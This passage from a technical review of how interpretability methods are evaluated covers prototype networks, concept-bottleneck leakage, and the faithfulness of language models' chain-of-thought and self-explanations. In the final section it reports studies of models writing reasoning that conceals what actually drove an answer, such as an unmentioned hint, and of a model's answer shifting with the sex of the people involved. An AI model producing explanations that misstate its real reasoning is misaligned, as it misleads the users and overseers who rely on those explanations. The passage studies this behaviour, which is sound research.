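The score was higher for people who made fewer moves and took less time. People who received useful explanations did better than those with empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than those with none. The groups did not differ detectably in satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.85), so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed the benefit of the useful explanations.

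The placebo also controlled for a flaw in the interface. Most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which interrupted both groups that got explanations but not the group without them. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and their filter for careless or unfinished attempts removed 27 of the 97 people who took the test. Removing people this way can make randomly assigned groups differ.

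### Seeds, tuning and decisions made in advance

A network's explanations can change with its random starting weights, so researchers should train each model several times with different seeds. In the three-cell example, suppose they train five interpretable models and five twins. Scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the difference between two explanations of the same model has a standard deviation of only 0.02.

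| Part of the gap | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Model | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

The smaller effect is more certain because both explanations describe the same trained network, so much of the variation between runs cancels out. That variation still affects the model part, and addressing it would take more training runs rather than more test images.

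Bin Tareaf and colleagues used five seeds but chose each model's settings on the first data split only, so, as they note, the variation they report excludes any effect of tuning. They also considered five runs too few for significance tests and based their main tests on individual predictions from one run.

Unequal tuning can favour either side. In *B-cos Networks*, a B-cos DenseNet-121 was 1.1 points less accurate than the conventional version. Training it for longer with a better schedule closed the gap, but the conventional version did not get the same extra training. Conversely, in *B-cos Alignment*, B-cos ConvNeXt networks lost 4.4 to 5.0 points under a training recipe that other researchers had optimized for the ordinary versions. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers who run a comparison to introduce a new model can unintentionally favour it. An equal tuning budget means trying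 a similar number of settings for each model, and post-hoc explainers need tuning too.

Before seeing the results, researchers should choose their metrics and the smallest difference that would matter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that a loss of less than 0.005 in AUC would be negligible. Their glass-box model scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best of the nine alternatives, and their tests ruled out a loss as large as 0.005 against any of them. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, which can mean only that a study is too small. They fixed their plan in dated files but, unlike Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, did not register it externally.

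The models also need the same input features. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features that people would usually acquire only after a heart diagnosis, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and the best and worst models then differed by less than 0.005. If only one model had been given those two features, its advantage in AUC would have come mostly from the features.

Finally, the comparison should report each result separately. El-Mahmoud and colleagues report six properties of each explainer, including faithfulness, repeatability and cost, without combining them into a total.

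### A checklist

1. State whether the claim concerns the AI task, the explainability task or what people do with the system.
2. Train a black-box twin with the same data, input features, backbone and tuning budget. List any remaining differences, such as missing biases.
3. Choose the metrics, the post-hoc explainers, the number of seeds and the smallest difference that matters before looking at test results. Register the plan publicly if possible.
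4. Report the accuracy of both models separately from any score for their explanations.
5. Score the built-in explanation, a post-hoc explanation of the same model and the same kind of post-hoc explanation of the twin. Use the same test inputs for all three.
6. Publish all three scores and both parts of the gap, with intervals. Repeat the calculation with several post-hoc explainers.
7. Remove or weaken the interpretability component, changing one thing at a time.
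8. If the models differ in accuracy, add a twin with matched accuracy and report what the matching cost in data and computing.
9. Run the whole test on random or shuffled explanations and report their scores beside the real ones.
10. If the claim concerns people, show every group the same predictions, including some wrong ones, and give one group a placebo explanation.
11. Report every metric chosen in advance, including those that favour the twin.

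## What have comparisons of prototype and concept models shown?

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks both label images through an intermediate step that people can interpret. Prototype networks use learned image parts, while concept bottlenecks use named concepts. Comparisons of these models often change the backbone, the training and the explanation together, so the conclusions a result can support depend on which of these the researchers held constant.

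### How a prototype network classifies

Most later prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019. It classifies a photograph of a bird in four steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, with a vector of features in each cell.
2. The network compares every cell with its prototypes, which are vectors it learned in training. Each species typically has about ten.
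3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity it found anywhere on the grid.
4. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give the formula for similarity, where d is the distance between a cell and a prototype and ε is a small constant:

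similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.11, so only close matches get high scores.

During training, the network also replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photograph of the same species. Developers can then show users a real image patch and say that this bird's head looks like that one. However, a cell can depend on much more of the photograph than the patch shown.

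### Consistency and stability

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) uses two scores that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that respond to the same body part, such as the head, across different photographs. It relies on part positions that people marked. Stability is the percentage of prototypes that respond to the same area of a photograph with and without added noise.

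Consistency is a form of plausibility, and stability is a form of robustness. Neither tests whether the prediction depends on the prototypes in the way the explanation implies. A network whose prototypes all responded to the head would have a consistency of 100%, even if some of those prototypes supposedly represented wings.

Both scores also depend on the backbone. In the results that Tan and colleagues list, ProtoPNet's consistency is 15.1% with ResNet-34 and 31.6% with VGG-19, although its accuracy is nearly the same (79.2% and 78.0%).

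### Backbones and drawing methods on FunnyBirds

FunnyBirds consists of computer-generated birds in 50 classes, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The benchmark's single-deletion score compares the importance that the explanation gives each part with the fall in the class score when that part is missing:

score = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation)

A perfect ranking of the parts scores 1, and an unrelated one scores 0.5 on average.

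The designers of the FunnyBirds benchmark drew ProtoPNet's explanations as boxes around the matching regions. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, replaced the boxes with the similarity maps used to draw them, and reported that the single-deletion score rose from 0.24 to 0.73. But they compared the published result for one network with results for networks they had trained themselves.

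They later found an error in the benchmark's published code and added an erratum with a cleaner comparison. All three columns below have the same accuracy, 0.94.

| Test | Boxes, faulty code | Boxes, corrected code | Similarity maps, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity (do explanations differ properly between classes?) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
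| Preservation check (do the important parts suffice for the prediction?) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Correcting the code raised the single-deletion score by 0.51, while changing how the explanations were drawn raised it by only 0.08. The original score of 0.24 could have been a warning, because it implies an average rank correlation of −0.52, so the explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. Similarity maps did worse than boxes on the preservation check because boxes mark more parts as important, and a box around the whole bird would always pass.

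Opłatek and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet with three backbones, keeping the data, the training recipe and the similarity maps the same.

| Backbone | Accuracy | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Preservation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| VGG-19 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

They conclude that accuracy and interpretability trade off, but the evidence is weak. ResNet-50 has the best single-deletion score but the worst target sensitivity, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs, almost as large as the gap to the other backbones. They also did not redo this comparison for the erratum. It is more certain that the backbone alone can change an explanation score by 0.25 or more. Anyone who compares a prototype network on one backbone with a rival on another could easily mistake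 the backbone's effect for a better design.

### Tuning for accuracy or for better prototypes

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, suspected that later prototype networks were more accurate than ProtoPNet mainly because their developers had tuned them better. They built a common framework, ProtoPNeXt, and tested it on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They gave each version of the network the same 12 days of computing on one graphics processor for an automatic search over training settings.

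ProtoPNet performed much better after one small change, which was to measure similarity by comparing the directions of two vectors instead of the distance between them. Even with the first settings tried in the search, the changed network beat the best distance-based network on all six backbones. On ResNet-50, the tuned network reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with published figures of 81.1% for the original ProtoPNet and 86.4% for a later, more complicated design.

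They then ran the search again with a different target, accuracy multiplied by a prototype score. The prototype score is the average of consistency, stability and sparsity, which rewards networks for using fewer prototypes. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Target of the search | Accuracy | Prototype score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 86.4% | 67.6 |
| Accuracy and prototype score | 86.2% | 81.4 |

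Over six combinations of backbone and prototype type, the prototype score rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points. The backbone, data and search budget were the same in each comparison, so the difference comes from what the search optimized for. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore have very different prototypes, and choosing a network by accuracy alone does not select for higher-scoring ones.

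A higher prototype score is weaker evidence of better prototypes when the search optimized for that score. Willard and colleagues measured it on new photographs, which guards against overfitting to the images but not against exploiting weaknesses in the score. They acknowledge that the score leaves out other desirable qualities of prototypes. They also didn't tune an ordinary network in the same way, so their experiment doesn't show how much using prototypes reduces accuracy.

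### Prototypes for a finished network

Tan and colleagues add prototypes to an ordinary network without changing its predictions. As in class activation mapping, each class has a weight vector v, and its score is the average match between v and the cells of the grid. They split the vector into a few prototypes, for example three:

v = p₁ + p₂ + p₃

The three prototypes' contributions then add up exactly to the original class score. To find the prototypes, the method looks for patterns that recur in the features of the class's training images, such as a head, a belly and a wing. It scales these patterns to approximate v and divides the remainder among them, trying not to change how each prototype's heatmap looks.

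On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, three initial prototypes per class gave an accuracy of only 16.4% with ResNet-34. Adding the remainder restored the original 75.1%. Dividing the remainder differently would give the same predictions, so the exact sum doesn't prove that the network detects a head, a belly and a wing.

This freedom does allow a controlled experiment. Tan and colleagues compared their way of dividing the remainder with a simple proportional split on the same fixed network, and theirs scored much higher on consistency and stability. Because the predictions were identical, the whole improvement came from the explanation.

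Their main comparison is less controlled because it uses different trained networks, so differences in the scores could come from the networks, the prototypes or both. With ResNet-34 on CUB, their prototypes had a consistency of 62.3%, compared with 15.1% for ProtoPNet and 53.3% for the best earlier design. On ImageNet, ProtoPNet's accuracy was 65.5%, 9.6 points below the ordinary network. But the researchers changed only the numbers of classes and prototypes in its released code, so proper tuning might narrow that gap.

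### Twenty-two metrics on a shared backbone

Schlinge and colleagues compared three designs using QuanProto, their library of 22 metrics, 13 of them new. ProtoPNet has separate prototypes for each class, while ProtoPool lets classes share them. PIPNet treats each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype and trains it to respond the same way to two altered versions of an image patch. All three used the same pretrained ResNet-50, grid size, data splits and visualization method, and each went through 50 tuning trials per dataset. The table shows results for CUB, where a prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the photograph.

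| Design | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

PIPNet was the most accurate design on all four datasets. Its prototypes were also the most robust, and the image regions they responded to were more clearly separated. Differences in backbone or data cannot explain this, but the designs differ in several other ways, including their training objectives and the limits they place on the final weights, so the study does not show the cause. Some of PIPNet's advantage follows almost directly from being trained to ignore changes in colour and brightness, since the robustness tests make changes of this kind.

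ProtoPNet and PIPNet give equally long explanations when length is measured by the number of prototypes per species. About 99.3% of the final weights were zero in both models, leaving roughly 14 prototypes per species in each. The count of active prototypes, which is 20 times higher for ProtoPNet, therefore exaggerates how much longer its explanations are.

Schlinge and colleagues also ran one comparison that changed a single factor. They pruned the ProtoPNet prototypes that seemed to respond to the background. Accuracy on CUB fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and they infer that these prototypes played a significant role. But the drop was smaller than either standard deviation (1.3 and 1.8 points), and pruning slightly raised accuracy on a dataset of animals in varied surroundings.

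Accuracies from different studies are hardly comparable. ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reached 70.2% accuracy here and 86.4% in a version tuned by Willard and colleagues, who used a different similarity measure and a backbone pretrained on nature photographs.

### How a concept bottleneck works, and how it leaks

A concept bottleneck gives each of its named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", a score, often between 0 and 1. A component called the label predictor then uses those scores to predict the species. Users can read the scores and correct them. If someone sees that the beak is straight, they can set "curved beak" to 0 and let the model predict again. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

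Developers can train the label predictor on the true concepts, train it on the scores from an already trained concept predictor, or train both components together. In joint training, errors in predicting the label also change how the model scores the concepts.

Leakage is the flow of extra label information through the concept layer. It resembles label encoding, except that the information is in the values of the scores and not in the choice of features. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model can learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. Its recommendations then improve, but the score no longer reflects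 tumour grade alone, as the clinician assumes it does. In this example, a rise in task accuracy is a sign of a worse explanation.

### Three ways to measure leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as surplus accuracy:

surplus accuracy = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

Parisini and colleagues use an intervention score, which is the accuracy lost when the model's own label predictor receives true concepts:

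intervention score = accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model's label predictor when given true concepts

The irrelevant-concept test from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* yields a gap in F1 scores for the ℓ concepts least correlated with the label:

gap(ℓ) = F1 from predicted concept scores − F1 from true concept values

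Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a concept bottleneck scores two concepts on their chest X-rays. "Cloudy patch" matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases. "Standing" is true of half the patients and has nothing to do with pneumonia. From the whole image, the network can recognize pneumonia 95% of the time, and it hides its verdict in the score for "standing":

| | Looks like pneumonia | Does not look like pneumonia |
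|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Lying down | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Rounded to 0 or 1, the score is always right about whether the patient is standing. The label predictor learns to answer "pneumonia" if the score is above 0.90 or between 0.10 and 0.50, and it is right 95% of the time. When a user enters the true value instead, it answers "pneumonia" for every 1 and "no pneumonia" for every 0, and is right only half the time. With accuracy in place of F1 to keep the numbers simple, the three measures are:

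| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus accuracy | 0.95 − 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Intervention score | 0.80 − 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gap with only "standing" kept | 0.95 − 0.50 | 0.45 |

Surplus accuracy is the most likely of these measures to miss hidden information. If the network could recognize pneumonia only 80% of the time, the surplus would be 0, while the other two measures would both be 0.30. The gap depends on the classifier used to detect the hidden information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* uses linear classifiers, which can place only one cut-off on a single score. In the original example, such a classifier would be right 72.5% of the time, and the gap would be about 0.23 instead of 0.45.

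Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models with almost the same accuracy on both concepts and labels but very different intervention scores, so accuracy alone can't distinguish such models. Each table cell lists the model with less leakage first.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial tables | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.990 and 0.991 | 0.000 and 0.301 |
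| Simple 2D shapes | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.965 and 0.965 | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| Simple 3D shapes | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 and 0.674 |

The two models for 3D shapes are both perfect by the usual standards, but one loses 67 points of accuracy when someone gives it the correct concepts. The two were trained identically, except that this model's training put a tenth as much weight on getting the concepts right. Parisini and colleagues point out that a good intervention score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

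They also tested the measures on models that cannot leak under their definition of leakage, because the models pass on only yes-or-no concept values and learn the concepts separately from the label. The Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure, was about as high for these models as for models that did leak. A measure based on the extra information that each concept score carries about the label stayed near zero, as it should.

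### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

CUB is also the standard test for concept bottlenecks on images. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues asked how much of the reported accuracy on CUB comes from the concepts.

The dataset has two sets of labels for the same 112 concepts. For the per-image labels, one crowd worker per photograph recorded what they could see. The per-species labels, which most researchers use, give every photograph of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote. The two sets agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, partly because a bird's legs or tail may be out of sight. Models trained on per-species labels predict those labels with about 95% accuracy, so they must be inferring some concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the image.

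Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the true per-image concepts, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 72.6%, about 35 points higher. That gap would disappear if the per-species labels were treated as the true ones, because each species has its own list of concepts and a lookup table could use it to name every bird correctly. The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, since the per-image labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label cannot record a shade of brown.

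They then froze the trained models and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the concept scores alone. If a model is more accurate than its probe, it may be using information that is not in its concept scores. The audit includes a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector as well as a score and predicts the label from the vectors.

| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Gap in points |
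|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Concept embedding model | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |
| Concept embedding model | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |

As a control, they fitted the same kind of probe to the embedding model's vectors. It reached 75.0% and 68.6%, close to the model's own accuracy, so a weak probe is unlikely to explain the gaps for the embedding model.

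The small gaps for the ordinary bottleneck do not rule out leakage, because the scores themselves can carry information about the species. To find out how this information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained a series of models that differed in how much of the photograph each feature could depend on. They kept the training objective, scoring method and probe the same.

| Area each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
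|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The researchers conclude that most of the information about the species comes from outside the local patch. But some of the fall probably occurred because a model that sees only 9 × 9 pixels can't recognize a wing pattern, since concept accuracy fell as well. The researchers also acknowledge that the networks differed in more than patch size.

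Joint training used the same 33-pixel network and labels and changed only the training objective, by adding the species to it. This raised the probe's accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the score for the AI task improved while the explanation got worse.

Localization scores are also unusually informative for the 33-pixel network, because each concept score comes from one known patch and a peak in the wrong place therefore counts against the model. With per-species labels, 80% of the peaks for head concepts fell near the right part, but only 18% of the peaks for body concepts did. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The architecture was the same, so the per-species labels must have taught the model to use the head, which helps tell species apart, as a stand-in for the rest of the bird.

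In a final test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept names and compared the effect with blurring a random area. The 33-pixel network's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than with a random blur. The embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than with a random blur. Yet blurring the part changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone who read its concept scores would have had little idea why.

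### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, mainly because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to identify reptiles unless it gets that information in some other way. A model that uses only its named concepts is of little practical use if people won't accept a large loss of accuracy.

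The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let Y be the label, X the image, C the true concepts and R the part of the model's internal representation that holds the leaked information. I(Y; R | C) is the information R gives about the label beyond what the concepts give.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The leaked part makes up for everything relevant that the concepts miss.
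- **Localization:** what the model knows about each named concept stays in the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting that concept.

Localization is hard to train for directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for predicting the wrong label after someone has entered all the true concepts, and expects the network to learn localization because it is the simplest solution.

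The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. One model has 500 unnamed activations in addition to its concept scores and is trained with the penalty. The other has only the 22 concepts, and its label predictor was trained on their true values.

| | With 500 unnamed activations | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The leaky model also responded better to corrections. To check whether the two models use concepts the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two concept-only models with different random seeds (4.45). Without the penalty, a leaky model shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model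 is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

The argument about incomplete concepts is strong, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it. They ask only that researchers find out where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The evidence about interpretability is weaker. The penalty trains the model on full sets of corrected concepts, so doing well on corrections afterwards is not independent evidence that the model reasons with concepts. In another of the paper's experiments, the penalty also made an otherwise opaque network correctable, even though that network had no bottleneck and had never been trained to predict concepts.

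The comparison of weights is also inconclusive, because 500 small weights on unnamed activations could together have a larger effect than five large weights on named concepts. Something outside the 22 concepts must account for most of the 25.7-point gain in accuracy. A more direct test would replace the unnamed activations with those from another photograph, keep the concept scores, and count how many predictions change.

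## How should language models that explain themselves be judged?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can explain an answer it has already given. In both cases the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so developers cannot retrain the model to change one and assume the other stays the same. A chain of thought is also harder to judge because the model processes it while writing the answer, so it can help produce the answer as well as explain it.

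Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of medical questions correctly when it answers at once, and 82% when it reasons first. The 12-point gain shows better performance on the AI task, but it doesn't show whether the written reasoning reflects what caused the answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose option E on a multiple-choice algebra problem. When given a hint pointing to B, the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint, even though the hint had probably changed its answer.

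### A faithfulness measure that followed accuracy

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used a cheap measure of unfaithfulness. They asked a model each question twice, with and without a chain of thought, and counted how often the two answers matched:

unfaithfulness = (questions with the same answer both times) / (all questions)

They reasoned that if the model gives the same answer anyway, its written reasoning is probably a justification added afterwards. In the one family of models they tested, a 13-billion-parameter model looked more faithful than smaller or larger ones.

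Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test with three other families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that some small models scored as unfaithful because they favoured one letter, such as A, whatever the question. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without a chain of thought, and counted how often the model chose the same letter as before:

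normalized unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / (share of questions with the same letter after shuffling)

Across models and benchmarks, accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the original measure (R² = 0.025) but 74% in the normalized one, on which more accurate models scored as less faithful.

Four invented models show how this can happen. They answer questions with four options each, and writing out the reasoning makes none of them more accurate.

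| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalized unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Can answer 60%, guesses the rest | 70% | 70% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Can answer everything | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4.0 |

The normalization works for the first two models, which are equally inaccurate and now get the same score. But an accurate model keeps choosing the right option when its letter changes, so the divisor is small and the score is high. In this example, the normalized score is exactly four times the accuracy. Part of the correlation that Bentham and colleagues found may therefore come from their normalization.

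The original measure also depends on accuracy when models are very good. If a model is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two sets of answers must match on at least 90% of the questions.

Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may already hold the information in their reasoning steps in their weights. They do not conclude that accurate models explain themselves badly, and they advise against using this measure to assess faithfulness. The measure shows whether a model needs its reasoning steps to reach its answer, but a model that does not need them might still use them.

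### Newer measures

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

- Its reasoning and answer are consistent, both with and without the inserted argument, or it openly justifies any change of position.
- The inserted argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

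In a test of 12 open models on 7,186 problems, 49.7% of the scorable results were unfaithful. The correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31) after controlling for the model and the type of task. This does not contradict Bentham and colleagues, who studied differences between models, because controlling for the model removes those differences.

The RFEval score also depends on how a model handles bad arguments. If the model points out the inserted flaw and returns to its original answer, it fails the second condition, even though its reasoning may explain that answer well. Han and colleagues found that inconsistency caused more failures than a lack of influence.

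They also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that this training rewards correct answers and tidy formatting without rewarding consistent reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues looked at individual answers instead of whole models. They tested how well various scores could pick out the unfaithful chains of thought among about 1,300 that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. In the table, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

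| Score | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by a language model | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.703 | – | – |
| Step removal (633 answers only) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

Knowing that an answer was wrong worked better than any purpose-built metric, and only the language model's ratings did better. The step-removal metric deletes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the model's probability for its answer changes. A large change is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, but the metric tended to rank the chains backwards. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can fill in a missing step if it really solved the problem, but not if it wrote a justification to fit its answer. If so, the metric penalizes ability, much as removal tests on images can penalize a robust classifier.

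The labels show the opposite of what Bentham and colleagues found. Annotators judged the reasoning unfaithful for 45% of the incorrect answers but only 14% of the correct ones. But the annotators could not see the model's computation, and they may have been more likely to call reasoning unfaithful when it led to a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human judgement to test faithfulness applies here too.

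*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports two newer unfaithfulness scores, one for the whole chain of thought and one for the final answer. Neither was consistently related to correctness across models and datasets. But the score for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. So a measure can be unrelated to accuracy and still depend on another property of the model.

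### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations without altering them. They ask a model about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collect its answer and explanation. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

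gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions improve from 75% to 83% correct, the gain is 8 of a possible 25 percentage points, or 32%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, average gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

For the ten models with published figures, the explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer in 6% to 15% of cases. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

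A positive gain does not show that a model has special knowledge of itself, because a sensible guess about its reasons might help just as much. To test for such knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families.

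Outsiders' explanations therefore produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Only the remaining 5% to 12% is evidence that a model's explanation contains information about the model that an outsider lacks.

The gain is also hard to compare between models, because some models' answers are less predictable than others'. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B had almost equal gains, 35.6% and 34.9%. But even a predictor that always named each model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma. Qwen's gain was therefore 46% of the maximum possible, and Gemma's was 38%.

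These results come mostly from yes-or-no questions about tables of data. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) made a similar comparison using both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

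### Fixing the target and changing the explainer

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study first released in November 2025, separate the model from the explainer more completely. They freeze one language model, the target, and train copies of it and other models to explain it. For two of their tasks, the correct explanation is the measured result of an experiment on the target:

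- **Replacing an activation.** The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of" and replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output changes, and to what.
- **Removing a hint.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer has to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

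The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training an explainer does not change the target, so this design provides the separation that a language model normally lacks. The differences between the rows therefore come from the explainers.

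However, a trained copy is a post-hoc explainer that started from the target's weights, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer the same model as the target. Its high score does not mean that an ordinary language model can describe itself accurately. The untrained copy predicted a change for only 8.6% of the removed hints, although about half of the removals caused one.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, but the hint task results may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen has nearly the same knowledge as Qwen, so it may be able to predict Qwen's answer without the hint by answering the question itself. This shortcut is less useful for replaced activations, where the copy's lead was smaller, but in that task a different model also has to interpret activations in an unfamiliar format.

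The third task shows how much the format can matter. The explainers described internal features of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. These features are patterns of activity that each respond to something in the text, such as city names. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger explainer, needed an extra layer to translate the target's activations into its own format. Training that layer in advance raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The target's trained copy scored 49.7.

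The reference for this third task was also weaker. Li and colleagues compared descriptions with automatically generated labels, which they treated as correct, and measured how well a description predicted when a feature was active. The trained copy scored 45.1 on the second measure and the labels scored 43.3, so the labels cannot be a reliable standard.

### When the scoring procedure outweighs the explainer

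Feature descriptions of this kind are usually scored automatically. One language model, the explainer, reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description. Another then uses the description to predict the feature's activity in other texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured what affects the scores, using features from sparse autoencoders. The study varied five things separately: the collection of texts, the random sample of examples drawn from it, the explainer, the wording of the finished description, and the design of the autoencoder.

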